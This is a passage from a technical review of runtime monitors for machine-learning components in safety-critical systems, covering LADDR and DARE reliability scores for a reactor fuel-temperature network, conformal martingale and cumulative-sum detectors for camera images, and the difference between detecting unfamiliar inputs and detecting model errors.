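Chen and colleagues call their method Laplacian distributed decay for reliability, or LADDR. It gives each reading a score, called relative reliability, which is 1 at a training point and falls exponentially with distance:

L = exp(−2D)

D = √(Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² / s_i²)

Here x′ is the new reading, x the nearest training example and s_i a scale for feature i. A feature is any quantity in the comparison, such as flow. Chen and colleagues describe D as a Mahalanobis distance, but their matrix contains only user-chosen scales and no covariances. The training examples capture the relationship between flow and temperature. If no training example combines a strong flow with a hot plenum, a reading that does is far from all of them.

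The user sets each scale by choosing a width, which Chen and colleagues call the extrapolation diameter. This is the width of the curve around a training point at the level where L has fallen to 20 per cent. In their example, a training point lies at 0.5 and the width is 0.36, so L reaches 20 per cent at 0.32 and 0.68, each 0.18 from the point. Setting exp(−2 × 0.18 / s) equal to 0.2 gives

s = 0.36 / ln 5 ≈ 0.224

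An input 0.05 from the training point then scores exp(−2 × 0.05 / 0.224) ≈ 0.64, and one 0.10 away scores about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor accepts the nearer input and rejects the other.

The monitor accepts readings up to a distance of about 0.078, less than half the chosen width of 0.18, so a user who takes the width as the limit of acceptance will expect the monitor to accept more readings than it does. When only the nearest training point counts, the exponential curve has no separate effect on the verdict. The monitor then accepts every reading inside an ellipsoid of fixed size around any training point, and the width and threshold together set that size.

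The monitor combines distances across features, so small deviations add up. If three features of width 0.36 are each 0.05 from the nearest training example, the score is about 0.46 and the monitor rejects the reading, although it would accept any one of these deviations alone.

### The reactor simulation

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on the fuel-temperature network introduced earlier. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. They deliberately made the network inaccurate so that the monitor would have errors to detect.

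The first set contained 1,024 simulated transients in which the failing pump ended at between 51.6 and 100 per cent of its normal speed. The network was trained on ten per cent of this data, which LADDR also used as its examples, and the rest was used for testing. The second set contained 250 transients that were more severe, with the pump ending at between 0 and 38.7 per cent of normal speed, and neither the network nor the monitor had used any of them.

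Scoring the network's own estimate along with the two inputs makes a large difference. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of a flow of 350 kilograms per second with a plenum at 520 °C, which is close to their training data. A monitor that checked only the inputs would give this reading a high score. But if the network estimates 690 °C, a monitor that also checks the estimate gives a score of practically zero, because the fuel in the training data reached that temperature only at flows of about 260 to 280 kilograms per second. LADDR can therefore catch a bad estimate from a familiar input by comparing it with the right answers for similar inputs. The experiment does not show how well the inputs alone would have worked.

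With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Estimates | Familiar transients | More severe, unseen transients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Correct but rejected (false alarms) | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong but accepted (missed detections) | 635 | 400 |
| Wrong and rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |

A missed detection here is an estimate that the monitor accepted even though it was wrong by more than 10 °C. Chen and colleagues summarise such counts with three measures.

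Peril is the share of accepted estimates that are wrong. For the familiar transients it is 635 / (635 + 13,825), or 4.4 per cent, and for the severe ones 400 / (400 + 6,865), or 5.5 per cent.

Degradation is the share of correct estimates that the monitor rejects. It rises from 6.3 per cent (931 of 14,756) to 35.5 per cent (3,783 of 10,648).

Ineptitude is the share of all verdicts that are wrong in either direction. It rises from 8.0 per cent (1,566 of 19,475) to 28.8 per cent (4,183 of 14,535).

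Without the monitor, 24 per cent of the network's estimates on familiar transients and 27 per cent on severe ones would have been wrong. The monitor rejected 87 per cent of the wrong estimates on the familiar transients and 90 per cent on the severe ones. However, more than half of the estimates it rejected on the severe transients were correct. The network was almost as accurate there as on the familiar transients, but the monitor had too few nearby examples to support the network's estimates.

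Peril depends on the network's accuracy as well as on the monitor, so a better network would have lowered it with no change to LADDR. The counts also cover only part of the simulated data. Each transient had 2,000 time steps, so the severe set alone had half a million readings, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they selected the 14,535 they counted.

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often readings arrive. Eggers and Anderson give the example of software that detects cyber intrusions in nuclear plants, where a 2 per cent false-alarm rate on readings taken every second would mean 1,728 alarms a day. If LADDR's 6.3 per cent rate carried over to normal running, with one correct estimate per second, it would reject more than 5,400 of them a day. That could be acceptable if the fallback held the last value for a second or two, but not if each rejection shut the plant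 down.

### Choosing the widths

Narrower widths reduce peril but increase degradation. Chen and colleagues searched for the best widths on the training set with three aims. All three searches gave a width of 0.0254 for both inputs on a normalised scale. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor then accepts deviations of only about 0.005. The best width for the estimated temperature varied with the aim. At 0.064, the monitor accepted no wrong estimates but rejected 10.5 per cent of the correct ones. At 0.113, it rejected no correct estimates, but 11.6 per cent of those it accepted were wrong. At 0.072, it made the fewest mistakes overall, with a peril of 2.7 per cent and a degradation of 7.9 per cent.

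Widths optimized on one data set leave no margin for new data. In work by Shorthill and colleagues, widths of 26.8 kilograms per second for flow and 22.8 °C for the plenum gave zero peril on the training set, but a monitor with these widths accepted about 500 wrong estimates on new transients of the same kind. The researchers recommend choosing widths on engineering grounds and setting them somewhat narrower than the optimum. An engineer might start from the distance over which the fuel temperature could change by half the permitted error.

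They also suggest using the width to guide data collection. If the designer is willing to rely on the network within a certain distance of a training point, the training simulations should be spaced more closely than that. This gives a numerical standard for how much data is enough, at least for a model with few inputs.

*Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024) proposes basing the distance on the variance of each feature, which would leave less of the choice to the user. This gives a convenient starting value, but variance only measures how much a signal moves. The network might be very sensitive to small changes in a signal that varies widely, and a distance based on variance would then be too large.

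### From LADDR to DARE

The journal version, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, appeared in 2024. Shorthill and colleagues describe the developed method in the same year under the name Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE). Its score is

r = Q × (1/N) Σ K(x′, x_i)

K measures how close the new reading is to one training example, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over N nearby examples. Q is the model's performance on its training data. LADDR would give a high score to a reading close to a single faulty training example. With N = 3, two more examples must also be reasonably close for a high score.

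The user can also choose among five curves for K, including LADDR's exponential, which is the default, and tophat, which is 1 within a fixed distance and 0 beyond it. When the score is an average, the curve's shape affects the verdict because it determines how much one very close example can make up for two distant ones. Shorthill and colleagues found no single best curve in their preliminary tests.

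They trained a network on 125 transients and tested it on three sets of 255 transients, each set containing 510,000 readings. The first set resembled the training data, the second reached higher fuel temperatures, up to 728 °C instead of 698 °C, and the third stayed colder. They set Q to 1, the threshold to 0.5, and the widths to 20 °C for both temperatures and 20 kilograms per second for flow.

DARE accepted no wrong estimates in any of the three sets. It rejected 10.8 per cent of the correct estimates on the familiar transients and 46 per cent on the colder ones. The published figure for the hotter set is 68.4 per cent, but it was calculated as if all 348,923 rejected estimates were correct. Without the monitor, the network made 108,590 wrong estimates in that set. If DARE rejected all of those, it rejected about 240,000 of the 401,410 correct estimates, or 60 per cent.

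These widths help explain why there were no missed detections. They require an accepted estimate to lie within about 4.3 °C of the true fuel temperature in at least one training example whose inputs are just as close to the current ones. The estimate could be more than 10 °C out only if the fuel temperature changed steeply between such similar states, which it evidently did not in this simulation. The result supports the method for a smooth, well-sampled relationship, but it should not be carried over to one with sudden changes between the training points, such as the onset of boiling.

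Smaller widths again made DARE reject more correct estimates. In one familiar transient, reducing all the widths from 20 units to 5 raised the share it rejected from 9.8 to 31.5 per cent. In one of the hotter transients, it rejected over 90 per cent with either setting, because only the first 25 seconds or so resembled the training data.

Shorthill and colleagues also tested drift by letting the plenum thermometer's error grow by 0.1 °C per second during a loss-of-flow transient. DARE rejected all 1,310 estimates that were out of tolerance, along with 376 of the 691 that were still correct. It could detect the false reading because the flow measurement stayed accurate, so the two gradually formed a pair absent from the training data. The error reached 20 °C in 200 seconds, much faster than ordinary calibration drift. DARE judges each reading by its position and not its rate of change, so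 it should also detect a slower drift once the error is large enough, but smaller errors would pass until then.

The score r measures closeness to evidence. Shorthill and colleagues call it the "instantaneous success rate" and describe it as the probability that the model gets a single input right, but their results do not support that description. A score of 0.5 was enough for acceptance, yet every accepted estimate was correct, and so were hundreds of thousands of estimates with lower scores. The score would have to be calibrated against observed errors before it could serve as a probability of success in a plant's risk calculation.

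They tried to convert r into a conventional reliability figure over many uses. With a perfect training score and closeness averaging 0.95, the reliability curve was erratic and fell as the number of uses grew, even though software does not wear out. They advise caution with the conversion formula and offer an average of r as a preliminary estimate instead.

### More inputs, and models with memory

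Chen and colleagues tested LADDR with only three features, and distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows. If every curve has a width of 0.36 and every feature is 0.05 from the nearest example, the score falls from 0.64 with one feature to 0.46 with three and 0.24 with ten. A user could widen the curves to compensate, but the monitor would then accept a much larger deviation in any single feature.

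Covering the space also takes more data, because each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Physical laws rule out many of these, so covering real plant data takes fewer examples than filling a full grid, but an accident can produce combinations that never occur in normal operation. Signals irrelevant to the estimate make the problem worse because they add distance without adding information. Chen and colleagues planned tests in higher dimensions, which Shorthill and colleagues still list as future work.

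LADDR also assumes a memoryless model, one whose output depends only on the current reading. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier readings, so it can give different estimates for the same current values. Comparing those values alone does not show whether the network's recent history was familiar. A monitor could compare a whole window of readings instead, but that brings back the problem of dimensions. The recurrent network that Wang and colleagues studied used ten consecutive readings of twelve variables, so each comparison would involve 120 numbers.

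In *DARE*, the software's web page, Chen and Bao report tests on memoryless networks and on long short-term memory networks, a kind of recurrent network. They describe the software as still in alpha.

Some models can also work properly far from their training data. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of networks trained to obey known physical equations, such as those for heat conduction. DARE would reject much of these networks' useful output because it counts only nearby training examples as evidence that an output is reliable.

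### Disagreement between models

Wang and colleagues used disagreement between networks instead of distance. They trained ten copies of the recurrent network from different random starting weights, gave each the same reading, and calculated the standard deviation of the ten estimates. Training makes the copies agree where there are data, but they can differ elsewhere, so a large spread is a sign that the reading is outside the region the data cover. This method doesn't need a width for each feature and works for models with memory, but it is an output monitor and has to run ten networks for every reading.

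Choosing the threshold was again difficult. Wang and colleagues first set it so that 99 per cent of the training readings fell below it. In a test on 14 transients, counting an estimate as correct if it was within 1.5 °C, the monitor missed no wrong estimates but rejected 1,805 of 5,773 correct ones, or 31 per cent. The ten networks agreed so closely on their training data that ordinary disagreement on new data exceeded the threshold. With a much higher threshold, above any spread in the training data, the monitor missed only 3 wrong estimates and rejected 86 correct ones. But they found that threshold using the same 14 transients, so the improvement may not carry over fully to new ones. Wang and colleagues advise caution with a threshold so far above anything seen in training.

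Agreement can also be misleading. Doak and Darling warn in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* that most methods of estimating a model's uncertainty also learn from data, so they can have the same gaps in knowledge as the model. Ten networks trained on the same incomplete simulations may agree on a wrong temperature. LADDR would reject the reading if it was far from the simulated ones, regardless of what the networks predicted.

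### Images and reconstruction error

A direct distance check works poorly on camera images. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and moving the camera slightly changes most of them without changing what the image shows. Compared pixel by pixel, an image of a familiar runway from a slightly different angle may be further from its nearest training image than one taken from a familiar angle with a vehicle on the runway.

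One common alternative is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Its developers train it on the same kind of images as the model, so it learns to preserve the features those images share. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original pixels x_i and the rebuilt ones x̂_i:

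E = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

An unfamiliar image should be reconstructed poorly and give a high error E. Developers can set the threshold from the errors on familiar images held out of training. Conformal methods rank a new image's error against such held-out errors to obtain a p-value, which helps combine evidence from several images.

The autoencoder replaces the search through stored examples with one pass through a network, which helps with speed. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists efficient computation and a limited number of false alarms among the requirements for real-time monitoring. But the autoencoder gives the engineer less explanation of a rejected reading. LADDR can identify the nearest training example and show which feature is too far away, while a reconstruction error shows only where the input image and its reconstruction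 differ.

Averaging over the whole image can also hide a small but important object. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder completely fails to rebuild an obstacle of 5 by 5 pixels, with an error of 1 in each. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that adds 0.0025 to E. A slight haze that causes an error of 0.1 in every pixel adds 0.01, four times as much, even if the model still works well in it. Scoring the image in small patches and using the worst score would make the obstacle stand out, but would also give each image many more chances to raise a false alarm. An autoencoder may also rebuild a plain, unfamiliar image almost perfectly, such as one from a camera with its lens covered, because a uniform grey is easy to compress. A conventional check on the image's brightness and variation would catch that.

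## How does a monitor weigh evidence over a run of readings?

A monitor that judges each reading alone either raises too many false alarms or misses slow changes. Suppose a camera supplies 20 images a second, and the monitor rejects any image that looks stranger than 99 per cent of familiar ones. If every image is familiar, it will still reject about 720 an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor may then accept every image from a lens that is slowly getting dirty, because no single image is strange enough. Fifty slightly strange images in a row are better evidence of a problem than one very strange image, but only a monitor that keeps a record of earlier readings can use that evidence.

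*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos, 2020) presents an early method for weighing evidence over a run of camera images.

### A p-value for each image

The developers shuffle their familiar images and split them in two. One part trains an autoencoder, whose reconstruction error serves as the strangeness score. The other part, the calibration set, stays out of training. The developers score every calibration image in advance and store the results. During operation, the monitor scores each new image and calculates its p-value:

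p = (calibration images that score at least as high) / (all calibration images)

Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images for a simulated braking system. A new image's p-value is the fraction of those images with a reconstruction error at least as large as its own, so if only 20 of them meet that condition, p is about 0.01. For a familiar image, every value of p between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so an engineer can interpret it without knowing how large a reconstruction error is normal. But because p depends only on how the errors compare, an unfamiliar image that the autoencoder reconstructs well gets an ordinary p-value.

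If no calibration image scores as high as the new one, the formula gives zero, which breaks the next step. The usual correction counts the new image as one of the calibration images, so p never falls below 1/2,041.

The autoencoder is variational, so it encodes each image as a range of possible codes. The monitor draws N codes at random from this range and rebuilds an image from each. Each input therefore gives N reconstruction errors and N p-values.

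### Betting that the p-values are small

The monitor combines the N p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ e · pₖ^(e−1) de

M is called a martingale, a term for a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the wealth by e · p^(e−1), where e sets how bold the bet is. With e near 0, the wealth grows sharply on very small p-values and shrinks on almost all others, while e = 1 leaves it unchanged. If all p-values are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Nobody knows the best e in advance, so the integral divides the starting unit evenly over all values of e from 0 to 1.

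For a single p-value the integral works out as

M = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

With p = 0.01 this gives 4.45. Two p-values of 0.01 give 25.5, and two of 0.5 give 0.49.

In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses this rule to set alarm thresholds. A threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. A wealth of 4.45 is weak evidence, since a fair game could reach it up to 22 per cent of the time. A wealth of 25.5 is stronger, since the limit is 4 per cent. Two independent p-values of 0.01 or less would occur only once in 10,000 pairs, but they carry less weight in the martingale because the gambler spread the stake over many bets and was free to stop at any time. At 0.49, the gambler has lost about half the stake, so ordinary readings count against an alarm.

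Ten p-values of 0.05 give a wealth of about 2,100, although none of them would trigger a monitor that rejects single readings below 0.01.

### Adding up evidence over time

For each new image the monitor updates a cumulative sum, S, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln M_t − δ)

The published formula adds M itself, but M becomes so large that the experiments used its logarithm. The monitor subtracts the allowance δ at every step so that ordinary fluctuations do not accumulate. It also keeps the sum from falling below zero. Otherwise, an hour of ordinary images would push the sum far below zero, and readings from a new problem would have to raise it all the way back up before the alarm sounded.

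One setting in the 2020 experiments was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values of an image are 0.01, ln M is about 19 and the sum rises by 13. Twelve such images in a row raise the alarm, which takes 0.6 seconds at 20 images a second. If the p-values are all 0.05, the sum rises by only 1.7 per image and the alarm takes 4.7 seconds. After a single strange image, two ordinary images with p-values around 0.5 bring the sum back to zero.

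A lower τ shortens the detection latency in both cases but lets shorter disturbances raise false alarms. The designer therefore has to account for the fallback's timing condition when choosing τ.

### Tests in a simulator and on road images

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) repeated the earlier simulator tests and added images from real roads. Both papers also tested a faster monitor. It uses a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point, and an image's distance from that point is its strangeness score. This network cannot generate variations of an image, so the monitor takes its N p-values from the last N images instead. It raises an alarm when M passes a threshold, without a cumulative sum.

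In the braking test, a car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The network was trained on images with rain settings from 0 to 20, on a scale that goes up to 100. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain gradually rose above 20. The network's error was normally about half a metre, but in one rainy run it reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

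The table combines the results of both monitors at several settings. A missed detection is a run with unfamiliar images and no alarm.

| Test | Unfamiliar input | False alarms | Missed detections | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated braking | Heavier rain | 0–2 of 108 runs | 0–1 of 92 runs | 0.6–1.0 s |
| Simulated steering | Lines painted on the road to mislead the network | Not reported | 0 of 105 runs | Not reported |
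| Estimating changes of heading from real road images | Sunny residential streets, after training on cloudy freeways | 0 of 50 runs | 0–1 of 50 runs | 1.4–1.9 s |

The cumulative sum was essential for the autoencoder. In the braking test, the values of M for familiar and rainy images overlapped by about 32 per cent, so no threshold on single images could have separated them.

These counts come from less than 13 minutes of driving, made up of 108 familiar braking runs of about 7 seconds each. Even zero false alarms in that time would be compatible with a true rate of one every five minutes. The researchers also searched for settings that gave a short delay and few false alarms, and they describe no separate runs for this search. The delay may look worse than it was, because they measured it from the moment the rain setting passed 20, when the distance estimate was still nearly as good as before.

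In one familiar run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly, which raised the score. To reduce such effects, the 2022 version weights each pixel by its influence on the monitored network's output. This made the monitor less sensitive to irrelevant details, but in the braking test it also delayed the autoencoder's alarms by about four images, or 0.2 seconds.

Computing time limits the choice of N. In 2020, the autoencoder needed 37 milliseconds per image with N = 10 and 75 with N = 20, while a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. With N = 20, the autoencoder would fall further behind with every image, although the paper describes all its detectors as fast enough for real-time use. On the computer used in 2022, N = 20 still took 65 milliseconds. The faster monitor took about 2 milliseconds regardless of N, and a direct search for the nearest training images took about 2 seconds.

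### What the guarantee covers

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They meet this condition if the calibration data and the new readings are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with cards from a well-shuffled pack. Reactor temperatures are not exchangeable, because a reading of 520 °C is usually followed by another close to 520 °C.

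The N p-values from the autoencoder do not meet the condition either. The 2020 paper treated them as independent, but in 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged that they are not, because all N reconstructions depend on the same input. If a familiar image is among the strangest 1 per cent and all ten of its p-values are about 0.01, M is about 180 million. In a fair game M would get that high at most once in 180 million tries, but here it could do so for one familiar image in a hundred. The inequality therefore does not support the low false-alarm counts in the table, which depend on thresholds that the researchers tuned.

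The faster monitor has a similar problem because successive images resemble each other. The researchers found that the correlation between scores averaged less than 0.1 over windows longer than nine images, and used a window of ten in their examples. Neighbouring images can still be strongly correlated when this average is low.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee does not limit missed detections. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the data can change while the p-values stay evenly spread, even if the score makes full use of the original distribution. A martingale that receives only those p-values cannot detect the change, however long it runs.

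### How badly dependence can break the test

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a martingale monitor on forecasts of weather, electricity use, traffic and other real data. It monitored forecast errors rather than the inputs to a control system, but successive errors depend on each other just as successive sensor readings do. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial, exchangeable data. On the real data, with no errors added, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, compared with an expected 7 or so at most if the guarantee had held. Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, since nobody had checked that conditions stayed constant. A cumulative-sum test on the same p-values also raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tried.

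The response to the alarms also made errors larger. Each alarm caused a filter that corrected the forecasts to adapt faster and reset part of its state. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the filter's worst error about twelve times as large as it was without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the error grew so large that the researchers ended the run.

The monitor also calculated its p-values from the last 250 scores rather than from a fixed calibration set. By the time the worst error arrived, those scores already included much of the disturbance, and its p-value was 0.011. A monitor that recalibrates on recent data can come to treat a fault as normal.

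Overlapping data are one cause of the false alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts that each covered 96 time steps, so successive scores shared 95 of their 96 values. In an artificial test where nothing changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Any monitor that scores a sliding window of readings can have the same problem. *CODiT* (2022), for instance, scores a window by whether it follows the time patterns that a network has learned. This uses the dependence between readings inside the window, but multiplying the evidence from overlapping windows would count the same readings many times.

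Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in the artificial test when the scoring rule was exactly right. On real data, it greatly reduced false alarms but gave no guarantee and made detection slow. Han and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with a deliberate, lasting change and in 8 of 45 unchanged runs. The median delay after the change was 405 or 501 steps, depending on how quickly the monitor received the true values. At one reading per second, that would be about seven to eight minutes, which might suit a check for sensor drift but not a braking system.

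### Tests that allow for dependence

One solution is to treat a whole run, such as a landing or a robot's task, as a single observation. Fallback-Safe MPC, the planning method for drones and taxiing aircraft, ranked one score per run to limit missed detections, and the same ranking can limit false alarms. If engineers record the highest strangeness score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th score in ascending order, the next successful run has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, provided it is exchangeable with the others. This holds however the readings within a run depend on each other.

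*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies this to robots, with a threshold that changes during the task because failure scores naturally rise and fall. *ConfGuard* (2026) does something similar for predictive maintenance, where each observation is a machine's whole record. Its limit on false alarms is an average over machines, so an unusual machine may have many more than the limit. The approach also needs many comparable runs. A robot can repeat a task a hundred times in a day, but a power reactor may run for more than a year between refuellings.

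Another solution is to test a statement that stays meaningful when readings depend on each other. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, used a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state of the plant. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and if the system behaves as its designers assumed, the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, whatever happened before. The monitor bets that it will rise. At each step it multiplies its evidence by

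1 + λ × (new B − old B)

where the stake λ depends only on earlier steps. With λ = 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and a fall to 0.09 multiplies it by 0.95. Ville's inequality applies here without exchangeable readings, because each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that came before it.

Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change during a run. With a permitted false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the standard threshold is 20. Their "patient" setting starts near 1,100 and falls to 20 by the end of the run, so brief early fluctuations rarely raise an alarm. Their "impatient" setting starts at about 7 and rises to 20. It detects problems earlier, but increases the limit on the false-alarm probability to 13.6 per cent.

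These settings were tested on a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. An alarm stopped the arm. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted space in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The monitor reduced this to 65 at the patient setting, 40 at the standard one and 19 at the impatient one. All three settings used the same evidence, so the results differed only because of when the alarm sounded. At the impatient setting, the monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the space within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

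This test checks the plant's behaviour rather than the learned component's inputs. It requires the plant's state, so it cannot be trusted when that state comes from the suspect model. Its guarantee also applies to each run separately. Keeping the total false-alarm probability at 5 per cent over 100 runs would mean raising the standard threshold from 20 to 2,000, which would delay every alarm.

Many designers accept thresholds that lack a general guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets the thresholds for its sliding-window detector by simulation, which controls false alarms only over a fixed period.

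### The present, the recent past and the near future

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose combining checks on three timescales. They argue that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident, because safety engineers design systems so that no single failure can. A model that keeps giving wrong outputs is more dangerous, since another part may fail in the meantime. The present-time check looks for a value outside its limits, the near-past check looks for patterns such as oscillation over several cycles, and the near-future check looks for a trend towards a limit.

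For the fuel-temperature network, the present-time check could measure the distance from the current reading to the training data, the near-past check could keep a cumulative sum of the strangeness scores, and the near-future check could extrapolate the flow. In one version of the network, the training data included no flows below 263 kilograms per second. If the flow is 300 and falling by 5 every second, it will leave the training range in about seven seconds, so the fallback has time to prepare while the network's estimate is still usable.

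At the Blayais nuclear plant in France, leaves from the rivers can clog the cooling-water filters and cause an automatic shutdown. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) describes the available data, which include the pressure difference across the filters and how often it has exceeded a threshold. Strong river flow and certain tides carry the leaves towards the intakes, so measuring the flow and tides outside the plant could give a warning before the pressure difference rises.

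To check recent readings, the monitor has to store them. One design in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) estimates the relevant quantities from the latest camera images, adds them to a rolling buffer and checks rules that cover the whole buffer.

Near-future checks can predict the system's behaviour as well as its inputs. The robot monitor that Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, developed combines a detector for failures already visible to the camera with a network that predicts the consequences of the robot's proposed action. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict a car's path and calculate its smallest margin from a collision. They put an uncertainty range around each prediction and adjust it with

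δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, δ_t the rate used to set the current range, and γ the speed of adjustment. The error e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, so each error widens later ranges. The method needs no assumption about the data, but it guarantees the error rate only as a long-run average. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, the rate could be as high as 14.6 per cent after 1,000 predictions, and an accident may be over long before then. The method also needs the true value after each prediction, which is available for a car's path but not for peak fuel temperature, because no sensor measures it.

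Each added check brings its own false alarms. Kaakai and Raffi reported results only for present-time checks, on a Renault system that inspects photographs of welds. In a test on 11,000 images, their rules for brightness and blur caught 90 to 100 per cent of the clearly disturbed images, depending on the disturbance, but 21 to 32 per cent of the alarms were false. A near-past check that waits for several alarms in a row would remove many of these if they were scattered at random, but it would not help if one dim lamp made every image look unfamiliar.

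## Is an unfamiliar input the same as an unsafe one?

Most of the monitors described so far measure how unusual an input is, but engineers install them to prevent accidents. A strange input may do no harm, and an ordinary one may lead to an accident. Four questions about an input are easy to confuse:

- Is it outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions that the engineers wrote down?
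- Is it unlike the training data?
- Does the model get it wrong?
- Would the system be in danger if it used the model's output?

A monitor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. "Missed detection" also means something different for each question, so a published miss rate is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know which question the test addressed.

### Where the answers differ

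Hodge and colleagues show some of the differences in a diagram of nested regions. The largest, W, contains everything the system could encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, lies inside C. M has holes, labelled B, where the model makes errors. In their example of a European car, the Chinese road sign is outside C, and the rare European one is inside C but outside M. A sign is in B if the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the resulting model never learned that sign. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for all three cases, which makes it easy to assume that one detector covers them all.

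The diagram has no region for unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and does not show which errors matter to the system. The network that estimates a reactor's fuel temperature from coolant flow and plenum temperature can also illustrate these cases.

A familiar input can be outside the ODD. Suppose the engineers permit the network's use only while the faulty pump keeps at least 70 per cent of its speed. The training simulations went down to about half speed, so a reading taken at 60 per cent is outside the ODD but close to many training examples. An input can also be unfamiliar but inside the ODD, as happens if the ODD includes running at low power but every simulation began at full power.

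In the severe pump failures, LADDR rejected thousands of correct estimates because their inputs were unfamiliar. The model can also be wrong when its inputs are familiar. The sodium in the plenum warms later than the fuel, so a reactor running at higher power whose pump has only just slowed can show the same flow and plenum temperature as one that has settled at reduced flow, even though its fuel is hotter. The network receives only these two readings, so it has to give the same estimate for both reactors. If the training data include both situations, the readings are familiar and no check on them can reveal the error, though a measurement of reactor power could.

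Some errors are harmless. If the network estimates 640 °C when the fuel is at 620 °C, the system may run the healthy pump faster than necessary, which only cools the fuel. But an estimate can be dangerous even when it counts as correct. Chen and colleagues accepted errors of up to 10 °C, so an estimate of 680 °C would count as correct when the fuel is at 688 °C, which is above the 685 °C limit used in the control system's demonstration.

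How much an error matters can depend on what the machine is doing. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision system overlooks unfamiliar objects. Overlooking a distant bird is less likely to cause a collision than overlooking a nearby tree. At high speed, missing an object in a single image can leave the drone no time to avoid it.

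### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. They regard OOD detection as only a substitute for it, based on the assumption that a network gives correct outputs for inputs like its training data and for no others.

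One of their objections to the substitute is that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. When they brightened a set of photographs, a network's accuracy dropped by about 13 per cent, but it still classified more than 80 per cent of them correctly. Someone has to decide whether those photographs count as OOD, and a monitor's test score depends on that decision. By contrast, developers can check whether the network classified a photograph correctly for any image with a known answer.

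The scope is also specific to one model. If developers retrain the network on the same data, it may fail on different inputs, and a monitor that caught the old errors may miss the new ones. A test of OOD detection would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure whether the network's outputs are correct.

To test how much the choice of target matters, Guérin and colleagues used three public collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things the network had no category for, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three contained small changes calculated to fool the network. With two networks per collection, this made 54 test cases.

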